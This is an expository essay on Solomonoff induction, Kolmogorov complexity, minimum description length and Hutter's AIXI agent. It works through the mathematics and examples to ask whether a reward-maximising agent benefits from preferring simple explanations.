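# Should a reward-maximising agent prefer the simplest explanation of what it observes? Solomonoff induction, AIXI and Occam's razor

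## The agent, its rewards and what makes an explanation simple

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Around 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built on it to define AIXI, a theoretical agent that acts as well as predicts. Both start with almost no knowledge of how the world works, and both favour simple explanations, a preference known as Occam's razor. Whether that preference helps an agent maximise reward depends on what "reward", "explanation" and "simple" mean, and all three have exact definitions in this field.

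### Action, percept and value

A commuter who has just moved to a new city drives to work each morning over the bridge or through the tunnel. She sees how heavy the traffic is and arrives on time or late. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, she is the agent and her choice of road is an action. The environment is whatever receives the action and responds to it, here the city's traffic. It returns an observation (clear road or jam) and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The reward might be 1 for arriving on time, 0.5 for a short delay and 0 for a longer one. An observation and a reward together make a percept.

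*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) sets out the definitions in their current form. A history is the whole sequence of actions and percepts so far, such as "bridge, clear, 1; tunnel, jam, 0; bridge, clear, 1". A policy, written π, assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to every possible history. "Take the bridge unless it was jammed yesterday" is a policy. An environment assigns probabilities to the next percept, given the history and the action just taken. The agent does not know the true environment, μ. These definitions allow a percept to depend on events any distance in the past, so today's jam may depend on something the commuter did in her first week. Much of control theory rules that out, as Legg (2008) notes in *Machine Super Intelligence*.

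"As much reward as possible" is still ambiguous, because it leaves out when the reward arrives. Legg compares two agents. One finds a reward of 0.5 at once and collects it at every step. The other spends 90 steps exploring, at an average of 0.1, and from then on collects 1 at every step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by 50 to 19. After 1,000 steps it trails by 500 to 919. To say which agent did better, one has to fix how much a later reward counts against an earlier one, and the usual device is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward a little more than the one before. Counting steps from the present, the discounted return is

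(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in an environment, written V, is the expected discounted return from the present history onward. Legg's quick agent has value 0.5 whatever γ is. His explorer has value 0.1 + 0.9γ⁹⁰, which overtakes 0.5 only when γ exceeds about 0.991. So a patient agent should explore here and an impatient one should not, and no fact about the environment settles how patient to be. The discount factor also fixes how far ahead an agent needs to look. With γ = 0.99, everything after the first 459 steps can change the value by at most a hundredth.

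If the commuter knew μ, she could in principle calculate the policy with the highest value, though the calculation might be enormous. But she has only her history, and must use it to predict what the traffic will do next.

### Many explanations for the same history

Suppose the bridge has been clear on all twenty mornings she tried it. Her record fits the rule that the bridge is always clear, but it fits equally well the rule that the bridge is clear for twenty mornings and jammed ever after. In Legg's numerical version, the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 looks like the odd numbers, so 9 should follow. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also yields 1, 3, 5, 7, and then 33. The added product is zero for the first four terms and 24 for the fifth, so multiplying it by a suitable constant can make any number come next. A longer record does not help, since a product with more factors can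 be zero for every term observed so far.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the philosophical worry behind this to Sextus Empiricus, who argued in antiquity that a general rule drawn from some of its cases is insecure, because an unexamined case may break it. David Hume raised a stronger objection in the eighteenth century. Our only evidence that past regularities are a guide to the future is that they have been so in the past, and relying on that evidence assumes what is in dispute. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes an establishment view among Bayesians that nobody can answer Hume outright, because every inference rests on assumptions brought to the data, and those have no absolute justification. He finds the same lesson in machine learning, where any learning algorithm needs biases that suit some circumstances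 and fail in others. The commuter must also bring assumptions to her twenty mornings, and the dispute is over which ones.

The medieval friar William of Ockham held that one should never posit a plurality without necessity. (The better-known line about not multiplying entities is John Punch's, from 1639.) Legg's modern wording is that among the hypotheses that fit the observations, "the simplest is the most likely". The Greek philosopher Epicurus, some sixteen centuries before Ockham, advised keeping every explanation that fits. Legg illustrates Epicurus's advice with a parent who comes home to find a chair pushed against the refrigerator and cookies missing from the jar. The daughter is the obvious suspect, but an unusually short burglar would also explain the scene. A parent who had ruled out the burglar would struggle to explain why the television was missing too.

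On its own, Epicurus's advice is almost useless for deciding what to do. If a watch shows one o'clock, the time may be one o'clock, or it may be three o'clock and the watch is two hours slow. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that someone who gave all such explanations equal credence would get nothing from owning a watch.

Bayes' rule, which dates from the same century as Hume, offers a way to combine the two. It is easiest to use in the form of odds. For two hypotheses h₁ and h₂ and data D,

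P(h₁ | D) / P(h₂ | D) = [P(h₁) / P(h₂)] × [P(D | h₁) / P(D | h₂)].

The left side gives the odds after seeing the data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing the data, and the second compares how probable each hypothesis made the data. Suppose h₁ says that a coin has heads on both sides, h₂ says that it is fair, and four tosses all come up heads. The two-headed coin gives this result with probability 1 and the fair coin with probability 1/16, so the odds shift by a factor of 16 toward the two-headed coin. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 for the two-headed coin now has odds of 16 to 1,000, and would need to see ten heads in a row in total before the two-headed coin became more likely than the fair one.

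Both formulas predicted 1, 3, 5, 7 with certainty, so the second factor in Bayes' rule is 1 and the data don't change the odds. Any reason to find the odd numbers a more credible continuation must already be in the prior. Occam's razor therefore has to apply to the prior, and Legg reads both maxims as conditions on it. Epicurus's maxim requires every hypothesis to start with a probability above zero, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Occam's razor requires the starting probability to fall as the hypothesis gets more complex, so using it requires a way to measure complexity.

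### Length as a measure of simplicity

The measure of simplicity that Solomonoff and others arrived at in the 1960s treats an explanation as a computer program, and a shorter program is a simpler explanation. A program explains a series of observations if it prints them. In the commuter's case, the program takes her choices of road as input and has to print the percepts she received. If the world is noisy, the program computes probabilities for the next percept instead. A deterministic program is the special case in which, as Rathmanner and Hutter put it, all the probability sits on a single outcome.

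Length depends on the language, so the definition needs a fixed machine to run the programs on. Alan Turing's model of computation from 1936 has a tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules for what the head does next. Because each list of rules is a finite text, one can number all such machines. A universal machine takes the number of any machine together with an input, and then does what that machine would have done with that input. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, adds that ordinary programming languages such as Python and Lisp can compute exactly the same functions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x on a universal machine U is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

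K_U(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }.

The version of K that matters here requires that no valid program be the beginning of another. This ensures that if each valid program is given a weight of 2^(-length), the weights sum to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

Bédard contrasts two strings of two million bits that a fair coin would produce with equal probability. The first repeats the pair 01 a million times, so an instruction of perhaps a few hundred bits can generate it. The second has no pattern, and nothing much shorter than a print command followed by the string itself will produce it. Their values of K therefore differ by almost two million bits. K also reflects regularity that symbol counts don't reveal. The first ten billion digits of π look random, and a code based on their frequencies uses more than three bits per digit, but a short program can print them all by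 computing a known series.

A counting argument shows that most strings are patternless. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ can be shortened by more than c bits. For example, fewer than one in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Short explanations of long records are therefore rare, but that rarity alone doesn't show that a short explanation captures something real, or give any reason to expect the world to follow a short program.

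What if two people choose different machines? Solomonoff, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and the American Gregory Chaitin independently proved the result that made the measure respectable, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) recount in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*. It is called the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V of the standard kind there is a constant c such that, for every x,

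|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses a fixed program that makes U imitate V, much as one can write a Lisp interpreter in Python. If we put this interpreter in front of the shortest V-program for x, U prints x. The shortest U-program for x is therefore longer than the shortest V-program by at most the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. The same argument works with U and V exchanged. For long enough strings, the constant is negligible.

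The effect of the choice of machine need not be small for short strings, and the invariance theorem does not limit its size. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to exploit this. Given any machine and any string whose shortest program is long, one can build a second machine that behaves like the first, except that it runs that long program when given one very short input. The string is then simple relative to the second machine. The same method can produce a machine that reverses which of two strings is simpler.

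Kolmogorov saw the difficulty in 1965. As quoted in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025), he doubted that a language could be chosen non-arbitrarily, but said that complexity estimates from "reasonable" languages should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. That may be true of *War and Peace*, but the commuter's twenty mornings, each with two possible observations and three possible rewards, take only about fifty bits to record, far fewer than the differences Kolmogorov was ready to ignore.

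### Three questions in one

"Should the agent prefer the simplest explanation?" now turns out to bundle together three questions that can have different answers.

*Should the agent believe only the simplest explanation, or weigh all of them?* Suppose a coin is two-headed, two-tailed or fair, each with a prior of one third. After four heads, Legg calculates, the two-headed coin has probability 16/17. Someone who believes only in that coin will bet on a fifth head at any odds. Someone who weighs all the explanations puts the chance at 33/34 and will reject some of those bets. Rathmanner and Hutter give a medical example in which the gap is larger. A test leaves a patient with a 10 per cent chance of cancer. Failing to treat a real cancer carries a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 0.01. Acting on the likeliest explanation, that the patient is healthy, has an expected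 loss of 0.1, while treatment has an expected loss of 0.009. The drawback of weighing everything is that the weights cannot sum to more than one, so each far-fetched explanation the agent includes leaves less weight for the sensible ones. Solomonoff addressed this by keeping every computable explanation and halving its starting weight for each additional bit of length.

Which explanation is simplest can depend on the language used to describe it. Under such a halving rule, a difference of a hundred bits between two machines can change the prior odds by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. In the coin example, it would take a run of a hundred heads to undo that change. Even after people agree on a machine, someone still has to decide how to write the observations as bits. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) gives an example from the study of language, where different binary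 encodings of quantifiers, words such as "all" and "most", can change which of them counts as more complex.

Simplicity might be an excellent guide to predicting what comes next but a poor guide to choosing what to do. A forecaster's mistakes don't affect the planets, but the commuter's choices determine what she gets to see. If two early jams put her off the tunnel for good, she may come to predict the bridge perfectly and never learn that the tunnel has become faster. She also has no need to predict the colour of the cars ahead of her, however much of her record it fills. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that simplicity may be well defined for comparing how much computation algorithms need, but calls the razor's wider relevance to decision making "obscure". AIXI, by contrast, relies on simplicity to choose its actions, using the same kind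 of weights that Solomonoff used for prediction.

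## 1960 to 1978: Solomonoff weighs every explanation by its length

Solomonoff's theory is about prediction, without actions or rewards. A forecaster sees the beginning of a sequence of symbols and gives probabilities for the next one, and nothing she does changes the sequence. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, trace the idea to the summer of 1956, when Solomonoff attended the workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought that every mathematical problem amounted to finding an input that would make a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff objected that predicting how a sequence continues did not have that form. McCarthy wondered whether it might, because if a machine printed the known part of the sequence and carried on, what it printed next would be a reasonable guess. The group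 did not develop McCarthy's suggestion further.

Many machines will print the same known part and then diverge, so McCarthy's suggestion needs a rule for choosing among them or combining them. Solomonoff had studied at the University of Chicago under the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose theory of probability rested on logic. He wanted a completely general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of Carnap's. In a technical report of November 1960, he proposed that a sequence should have probability 2⁻ⁿ if its shortest description, written as a binary program for a general-purpose computer, has n digits.

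Solomonoff was already working on the proposal's problems. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if each has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the weights for each length sum to 1 and the total over all lengths is infinite. Using only the shortest descriptions also restricts probabilities to powers of two, which rules out a coin with a 3/8 chance of heads. It also ignores every other description, against Epicurus's advice.

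Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, offered four models for assigning probabilities to sequences. One amounts to Bayes' rule with a prior that depends on the length of the input a universal machine needs to print the sequence. He thought the first model was probably equivalent to the other three, but conceded that he had few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's in Moscow, made the theory rigorous around 1970, and the usual modern definition rests on his work. According to Gács and Vitányi, Levin struggled with Solomonoff's informal arguments and came to appreciate them only later.

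### A program made of coin tosses

Levin's framework uses a monotone machine. It reads its program one bit at a time from left to right, and it writes its output one symbol at a time and never erases anything. It may print several symbols before it needs another bit of program, and it need never stop. Take a universal machine U of this kind and feed it the results of fair coin tosses, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. As a formula,

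M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x.

A program is minimal here if no shorter prefix of it already makes U print x. Counting only minimal programs keeps the sum finite, unlike the sum of 1960. Once the tosses have spelled out a program that prints x, any further tosses belong to the same event, so the formula must not count them again.

Each extra bit halves a program's probability because it requires one more coin flip to come out a particular way, so a particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰. All programs of the same length are equally likely. Gács and Vitányi see this as a revival of Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives one has no reason to distinguish. A string can have a large M because one very short program produces it or because a great many longer ones do.

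To predict, the forecaster divides. If she has seen x, the probability that y comes next is

M(y | x) = M(xy) / M(x).

This is the share of the programs that printed x, by weight, that go on to print y.

One would expect the shares for 0 and 1 to add up to 1, but they add up to less. Suppose that just three programs print x, each of 3 bits. One goes on to print a 0, another a 1, and the third calculates for ever without printing anything more. Then M(x) is 3/8 while M(x0) and M(x1) are 1/8 each, so the predictions are 1/3 and 1/3, and a third of the probability has leaked away. This leak is what makes M a semimeasure. Nobody can weed out the silent programs beforehand, because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will print again. (For related reasons M cannot be computed, only approximated from below.)

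Solomonoff disliked the leak and preferred to rescale the predictions so that they sum to 1, which changes the two predictions of 1/3 in the example to 1/2 each. He had a long technical argument about this with Levin and the logician Robert Solovay.

### The same thing as a weighted mixture

M has a second form, which looks much more like Bayes' rule:

M(x) = Σ w(i) νᵢ(x), with w(i) = 2^(−K(νᵢ)).

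Each νᵢ is an explanation expressed as a probability law, and K(νᵢ) is the length of the shortest program for that law. The list contains every computable probability law and every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, including M.

The two forms are linked because a universal machine can imitate any other. The first coin tosses spell out the code of some machine i, and the remaining tosses serve as that machine's input. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that machine i, running on coin tosses, prints something that begins with x. If its code is c bits long, all the programs that start with this code together contribute 2⁻ᶜ·νᵢ(x) to M(x). Adding these contributions over all machines gives the mixture. The two sums agree up to a constant factor when the weights are exactly 2^(−K). Sterkenburg reports the sharper result that the two forms define exactly the same class of functions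 if the universal machine can vary in the first form and the computable weights can vary in the second.

The mixture form shows how a theory built on programs can account for chance. One short program copies the rest of its input to the output. When that input comes from coin tosses, the program prints each string of n bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it represents the hypothesis that the sequence is pure noise. If its code takes c bits, M is at least 2^(−c−n) for every string of n bits. For a sequence that is partly regular and partly random, the first bits of the program describe the law and the later bits record the random outcomes.

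### What dominance guarantees

Every term of the mixture is zero or positive, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term:

M(x) ≥ w(i)·νᵢ(x), for every string x and every explanation i.

This property is dominance, and both of the main guarantees about M follow from it.

A common way to score forecasts is log loss. Each time a symbol appears, the forecaster loses −log₂ of the probability she gave it. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 1/2 costs one bit, 1/1,024 costs ten bits, and a probability of 0 for something that then happens costs infinitely many. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given what came before, so the losses add up to −log₂ of the probability of the string. The extra loss of the mixture, compared with explanation i, is therefore

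−log₂ M(x) + log₂ νᵢ(x) = log₂ [νᵢ(x) / M(x)] ≤ −log₂ w(i).

With w(i) = 2^(−K(νᵢ)), the right-hand side is the length of explanation i in bits. Someone who predicts with M therefore never falls more than 100 bits behind a 100-bit explanation. Over a million symbols, that averages at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per symbol.

The bound holds however the sequence was produced, even if an opponent who knows M chooses the symbols. Sterkenburg therefore presents it as a result about optimality among forecasting methods, separate from any claim about how the world works. He also points out that M's predictions do not always become correct on a sequence where some explanation's predictions do. For any two versions of M, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other, even though each version is on the other's list of explanations.

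### The theorem of 1978

Log loss is used to compare M with other forecasts, but Solomonoff's 1978 theorem compares M with the true probability law μ that generates the sequence, so it has to assume that such a law exists and is computable.

Consider a sequence of 0s and 1s, and rescale M so that its two predictions sum to 1. Rescaling can only raise M, so dominance survives. At step t, let e be the difference between the probability that M gives to a 1 and the probability that μ gives to it. A standard inequality states that the average extra log loss at that step, measured with natural logarithms, is at least 2e². Summed over all steps, the average extra loss is at most ln(1/w(μ)), by the argument of the last few paragraphs, and this equals K(μ)·ln 2. Dividing by two gives

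Σₜ E[(M(1 | past) − μ(1 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ),

where E is the average over the sequences that μ produces. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, states the bound for the errors on all symbols together, which makes it ln 2·K(μ), and allows for an additive constant.

If the true law takes 100 bits to write down, the squared errors of M's predictions add up to less than 35 on average, however long the sequence runs. M's probabilities are therefore off by more than 0.1 at fewer than 3,500 steps on average, and they converge to the true ones with probability 1. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered binary digits are those of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. M's probability for a 1 tends to 1/2 at the odd places and to 1 or 0, whichever is right, at the even places. M needs no advance information that the sequence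 has two interleaved parts or that π is involved.

The assumption is weak by statistical standards, because the symbols may depend on the whole past and the law may change over time in any computable way. If μ is not computable, there is no bound.

Even when the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't specify when the errors occur. They may come late, as they do when a long regularity suddenly breaks. The bound is also of little use for short sequences. Each squared error is at most 1, so the total over twenty predictions can't exceed 20. If the traffic in the commuter's city took 100 bits to describe, the theorem would limit her total squared error to 35, which is too high to constrain her first twenty predictions.

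Good probabilities also lead to good decisions, provided that the decisions don't affect the sequence. Hutter considers a forecaster who at each step picks the action with the lowest expected loss according to M, with losses between 0 and 1. Her expected loss per step approaches that of someone who knows μ, and the squared differences between the two losses add up to at most 2 ln 2·K(μ), again up to a constant.

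### Ten 1s and then a surprise

Suppose there are only two explanations, a 2-bit program for "always 1" and a 12-bit program for "ten 1s, then 0s". The prior odds are 2⁻² to 2⁻¹², or 1,024 to 1, in favour of "always 1". Both programs start by printing ten 1s, so observing ten 1s leaves the odds unchanged.

A forecaster who weighs both programs, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1, now gives the next 1 a probability of 1,024/1,025. If the next bit is 1, she loses about a thousandth of a bit. If it is 0, she loses log₂ 1,025, or about 10 bits, the difference in length between the two programs. The 0 rules out the 2-bit program, so she then predicts 0s with certainty and loses nothing more. Her total loss exactly equals the loss bound, because the rescaled weight of the longer program was 1/1,025.

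A forecaster who trusts only the shortest program gives the 0 a probability of zero, and her log loss is infinite.

The second forecaster's infinite loss comes from the scoring rule, so it doesn't settle the case for weighing every explanation. Under squared error, the second forecaster's loss is 1 and the first's is 0.998. Both then move to the 12-bit program and make no further mistakes. With a bounded score, keeping every explanation hardly matters when there are only two, but it does matter when there are many.

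### One explanation or all of them

Statisticians have a well-developed method for predicting with a single hypothesis, called minimum description length, or MDL. Jorma Rissanen, who usually gets the credit for it, said that he had built on Solomonoff's work. Given data x, one picks the law ν that minimises

K(ν) − log₂ ν(x).

The first term is the length of the law, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data using the law. A short law that fits the data badly reduces the first term but increases the second. The law with the smallest total is also the most probable explanation under Bayes' rule, so the method differs from Solomonoff's only in that the forecaster discards all the other explanations.

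Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, worked out how much worse a forecaster predicts when she relies on a single explanation, using two versions of the method. In the static version, she finds the best explanation of the past and adopts its prediction. In the dynamic version, she finds the best explanation of the past followed by a 0 and the best explanation of the past followed by a 1, and compares their scores. If the true law is among the candidates, the predictions of both versions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

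The bounds on the way there are very different. Let w be the starting weight of the true law. The total squared error, counting both symbols, is at most

- ln(1/w) for the mixture,
- 1/w + ln(1/w) for dynamic MDL, rescaled to sum to 1,
- 21/w for static MDL.

The single-hypothesis bounds are exponentially worse than the mixture's. For a true law of 12 bits, the three bounds are about 8, 4,100 and 86,000. For a law of 100 bits, the mixture's bound is 69 and the dynamic bound has 31 digits.

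Poland and Hutter show that no proof could improve this bad bound by more than a constant factor. Their example is a larger version of the ten 1s, with N equally weighted explanations. The true one is "always 1". Each of the others predicts 1s and then switches to 0s for ever, one at step 1, one at step 2, and so on up to step N − 1.

Let N be 1,000. At each of the first 999 steps, exactly one surviving explanation predicts a 0. The dynamic forecaster compares it with the best explanation that predicts a 1, finds that they have equal weight, and gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. Her squared errors over the 999 steps add up to 499.5. The mixture gives the 0 a probability of 1/1,000 at the first step, 1/999 at the second, and 1/2 only at step 999, so its squared errors add up to less than 1.3.

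The static forecaster does even worse if the explanations with earlier changes have slightly more weight. She then always adopts the one that is about to fail, and predicts a 0 with certainty 999 times.

The mixture adds the weights of all explanations that predict the same next symbol, so hundreds of them can matter together even if none stands out alone. A forecaster who considers only the best explanation for each possible next symbol ignores the rest. She has to eliminate wrong explanations one at a time, and there can be about 2ᴷ of them before she reaches a true explanation of K bits.

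The gap is not always harmful. Poland and Hutter give a second example in which the truth is a fair coin and the rivals are coins that land heads with probability 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2. With N such rivals, all with the same weight as the fair coin, the total squared error of MDL is at least (N − 4)/84. They take the proof from a companion paper of 2004, *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*. For a million rivals this lower bound is almost 12,000, while the mixture's total error is at most 14. But the error after n tosses shrinks roughly as 1/n, and the total is large only because tiny errors add up over an astronomically long time. Poland and Hutter call this tolerable in practice. They also cite proofs that, when the symbols are independent draws from one fixed law, the error at each step falls quickly under a mild condition on the weights.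 In 2005 they did not know how far such results extend beyond independent draws, though the run of 1s shows that they cannot extend to every case.

Someone who wants to believe the best explanation, and not only predict with it, can also end up holding a false belief forever. In one of Poland and Hutter's cases, the true sequence consists only of 0s, and the law that predicts this has a weight of 1/8. A rival law, with the remaining weight of 7/8, gives a 1 at step t a probability of 2⁻ᵗ. Under the rival, an endless run of 0s has a probability of about 0.29, so the rival's score (its weight times the probability it gives the data) never falls below 0.25, twice the true law's score. The forecaster therefore always believes the rival, although her predictions quickly become almost perfect. In other cases, two laws alternate forever as the best explanation.

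MDL as described so far allows the single explanation to be a probability law. A stricter reading of Occam's razor would use the single shortest program that prints the data. Hutter examined several versions of this, and they do worse. Prediction using ordinary Kolmogorov complexity K fails completely. On some universal machines, K(x1) is one bit less than K(x0) for every x, so a forecaster who picks the simpler continuation will always predict a 1, whatever she has seen.

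The most promising candidate is monotone complexity, Km(x), the length of the shortest program whose output *begins* with x. 2^(−Km(x)) is the largest single term in the sum that defines M(x), and for most purposes the two are close. Levin conjectured that Km(x) and −log₂ M(x) never differ by more than a constant. Péter Gács refuted this in 1983, but Km exceeds −log₂ M by at most a logarithmic term. This closeness isn't enough for prediction, because a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and small discrepancies in each can produce a large one in the ratio.

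For computable sequences without any noise, a forecaster who uses Km does converge. She gives the correct next symbol a score of 1 on all steps except at most Km of them. But she may also give the wrong symbol a score of 1, since these scores need not sum to 1. Hutter constructs a universal machine on which one 64-bit program prints 0s for ever and nearly every other 64-bit program prints some number of 0s and then 1s. On the sequence 000…, the shortest program that continues with a 1 is as short as the shortest that continues with a 0 for 2⁶⁴ − 2 steps. Over all those steps, the probabilities that M gives to a 1 add up to only about 44. The machine is unusual but not unreasonable, since any program for an ordinary machine runs on it with a 64-bit prefix added. Hutter left open whether some natural machine avoids the problem.

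With noise, the Km forecaster may never converge. Its scores are powers of two, the defect that had troubled Solomonoff in 1960. After rescaling, they can equal 1/3 or 1/2 but nothing in between. Hutter gives an example, which can be read as a choice of clothing, where this causes a permanent loss. It rains with probability 2/5 each day. Going without a coat brings a loss of 1 if it rains, a heavy raincoat brings a loss of 2/3 if it stays dry, and a light jacket brings a loss of 3/8 either way. At the true probability, going without a coat and wearing the raincoat both have an expected loss of 0.4, so the jacket, at 0.375, is best. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 1/3 or less will go without a coat, and someone who puts it at 1/2 or more will take the raincoat. The Km forecaster therefore never chooses the jacket, and its expected loss stays at 0.4 a day instead of 0.375, however long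 it runs.

For prediction, weighing all the explanations is better than picking one, and in the worst cases it is exponentially better. Most people who build predictors pick one anyway, because even a rough approximation to a mixture can take a lot of computation. Poland and Hutter observe that static MDL, or something close to it, is widely used in machine learning. A researcher who trains a neural network with a penalty against overfitting is in effect searching for the single best hypothesis, and afterwards uses only that network. Poland and Hutter advise anyone in this position to choose the set of candidates and their starting weights carefully.

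## 2000 to 2007: AIXI chooses actions by the same weights

Solomonoff's M doesn't account for actions that affect what comes next, such as the commuter's choice of road. Hutter extended M to include actions, and his agent AIXI uses the same weights both to predict and to choose what to do.

### Programs that respond to actions

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with an agent that knows the true environment μ and only has to calculate the best policy. Hutter then replaces μ with a weighted mixture of all explanations, as Solomonoff had replaced the unknown law behind a sequence.

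An explanation is now a program with a second input, a tape on which the agent writes its actions. The program reads the first action, prints the first percept, reads the second action, and so on. It has to print each percept before it reads the next action, so no percept can depend on a later action.

The actions add nothing to the length of the program, because the program does not have to predict them. A program for the commuter's city needs bits to describe the traffic but none to describe her habits. It also gives results for routes she did not take. If we feed it "tunnel" instead of "bridge" for the fourth morning, it prints what she would have met in the tunnel if the program were the right explanation.

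Write a for an action and e for a percept. The mixture ξ is the total weight of the programs that fit:

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−length of q), summed over the programs q that answer the actions a₁…aₘ with the percepts e₁…eₘ.

Like M, ξ can also be written as a mixture of environments ν, each with weight w(ν) of roughly 2^(−K(ν)), so it covers noisy environments too.

### The agent in one line

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent on one line. At step k, AIXI takes the action

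aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

- "argmax" picks the action aₖ that makes everything to its right as large as possible.
- Each Σ adds up over all the percepts the environment might return at that step.
- Each later "max" stands for a choice that the agent has yet to make.
- m is the last step of the agent's life.
- rₖ + … + rₘ is the reward from now until then, here without a discount.
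- ξ supplies the weights. Its actions and percepts before step k are the ones in the agent's actual history.

AIXI has no separate rule for learning, because the history in ξ does that work. Once a program would have printed something other than what the agent received, it drops out of the sum, and the surviving programs keep their relative weights. (Strictly, one should divide by the probability of the history so far. That divides every option by the same number and changes no choice.)

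The formula is easiest to read from the right. At step m, whatever has happened by then, the agent will take the action with the highest expected reward. At the step before, it averages over the environment's possible responses, assuming that it will choose well afterwards. It repeats this back to the present, maximising over its own actions and averaging over the environment's responses. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax.

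Looking ahead in this way is essential when rewards come late. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which the only reward is 1 for a win. An agent that maximised just the next reward would have no basis for choosing most of its moves. Whoever sets m decides how far the agent looks ahead, and Hutter considers this choice the only significant arbitrariness in the definition. He knew that no computer could evaluate the formula, and he also designed AIXI*tl*, a version with limits on time and program length.

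### Two buttons

AIXI weights explanations by simplicity, but it need not act on the simplest one. For example, an agent might have two buttons, A and B, and two explanations of the rewards they give. The first explanation is two bits shorter than the second, so it has four times the weight.

| | Weight | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Explanation 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

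With one step left, the expected reward is 0.50 for A and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.52 for B. AIXI therefore presses B, even though it is 80 per cent confident in an explanation under which A is better.

An agent that acted on the simplest explanation alone would press A for its whole life. Both explanations predict the same reward for A, so nothing the agent observed could count against the one it had chosen. If explanation 2 were true, it would collect only half the available reward.

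If the gap is three bits, the weights are 8/9 and 1/9. With one step left, B is worth 0.467 and A is worth 0.5, so AIXI presses A. With two steps left, AIXI presses B first if one press of B reveals which explanation is true. It can then stay with B if B gives 1.0 and switch to A if B gives 0.4, which is worth (8/9)(0.4 + 0.5) + (1/9)(1.0 + 1.0) = 1.022. The best plan fixed in advance is to press A twice, which is worth 1.000. Pressing each button once, in either order, is worth 0.967, and pressing B twice is worth 0.933. The formula allows the better plan because the second maximum stands to the right of the first sum, so the second choice can depend on the first percept.

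At a gap of ten bits the odds are 1,024 to 1. Trying B once costs 0.1 if explanation 1 is true. If explanation 2 is true, it gains 0.5 at every remaining step, including the present one. With n undiscounted steps left, trying B is worthwhile when

0.5n × (1/1,025) > 0.1 × (1,024/1,025),

which means n > 204.8. AIXI therefore tries B if at least 205 steps remain, and otherwise presses A to the end.

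*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how machine intelligence might develop beyond the human level, contrasts AIXI's exploration with methods that give an agent extra reward for novelty. AIXI explores only when it expects the knowledge to raise its reward, and it stops exploring once it is sure enough.

An explanation's length determines its weight, and the agent multiplies that weight by the reward at stake. A large enough gap in length can still decide the choice, because each additional bit doubles the number of steps needed to justify trying B. A gap of twenty bits requires 209,716 steps, and a gap of a hundred requires about 2.5 × 10²⁹. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, an explanation cannot make up for a hundred extra bits by predicting an enormous reward. In practice, AIXI will ignore such an explanation unless testing it sacrifices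 almost no reward.

### Correct predictions about the road taken

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem carries over to ξ almost unchanged. If μ is computable, the squared differences between ξ's predictions and the true probabilities have a finite expected sum along the history the agent produces, so the predictions converge to those probabilities with probability 1. Actions don't affect the proof, and Hutter calls them "pure spectators". Predictions several steps ahead also converge.

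*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a matching result for value. For any policy the agent follows, the value it expects under ξ converges to the policy's true value in μ. The result is on-policy, so the agent learns the value of the actions it takes but may never learn the value of the others. With the ten-bit gap and a short life, the agent at the buttons correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 each time it presses A. Its estimate for B stays at 0.4006, even if B would have given a reward of 1.0.

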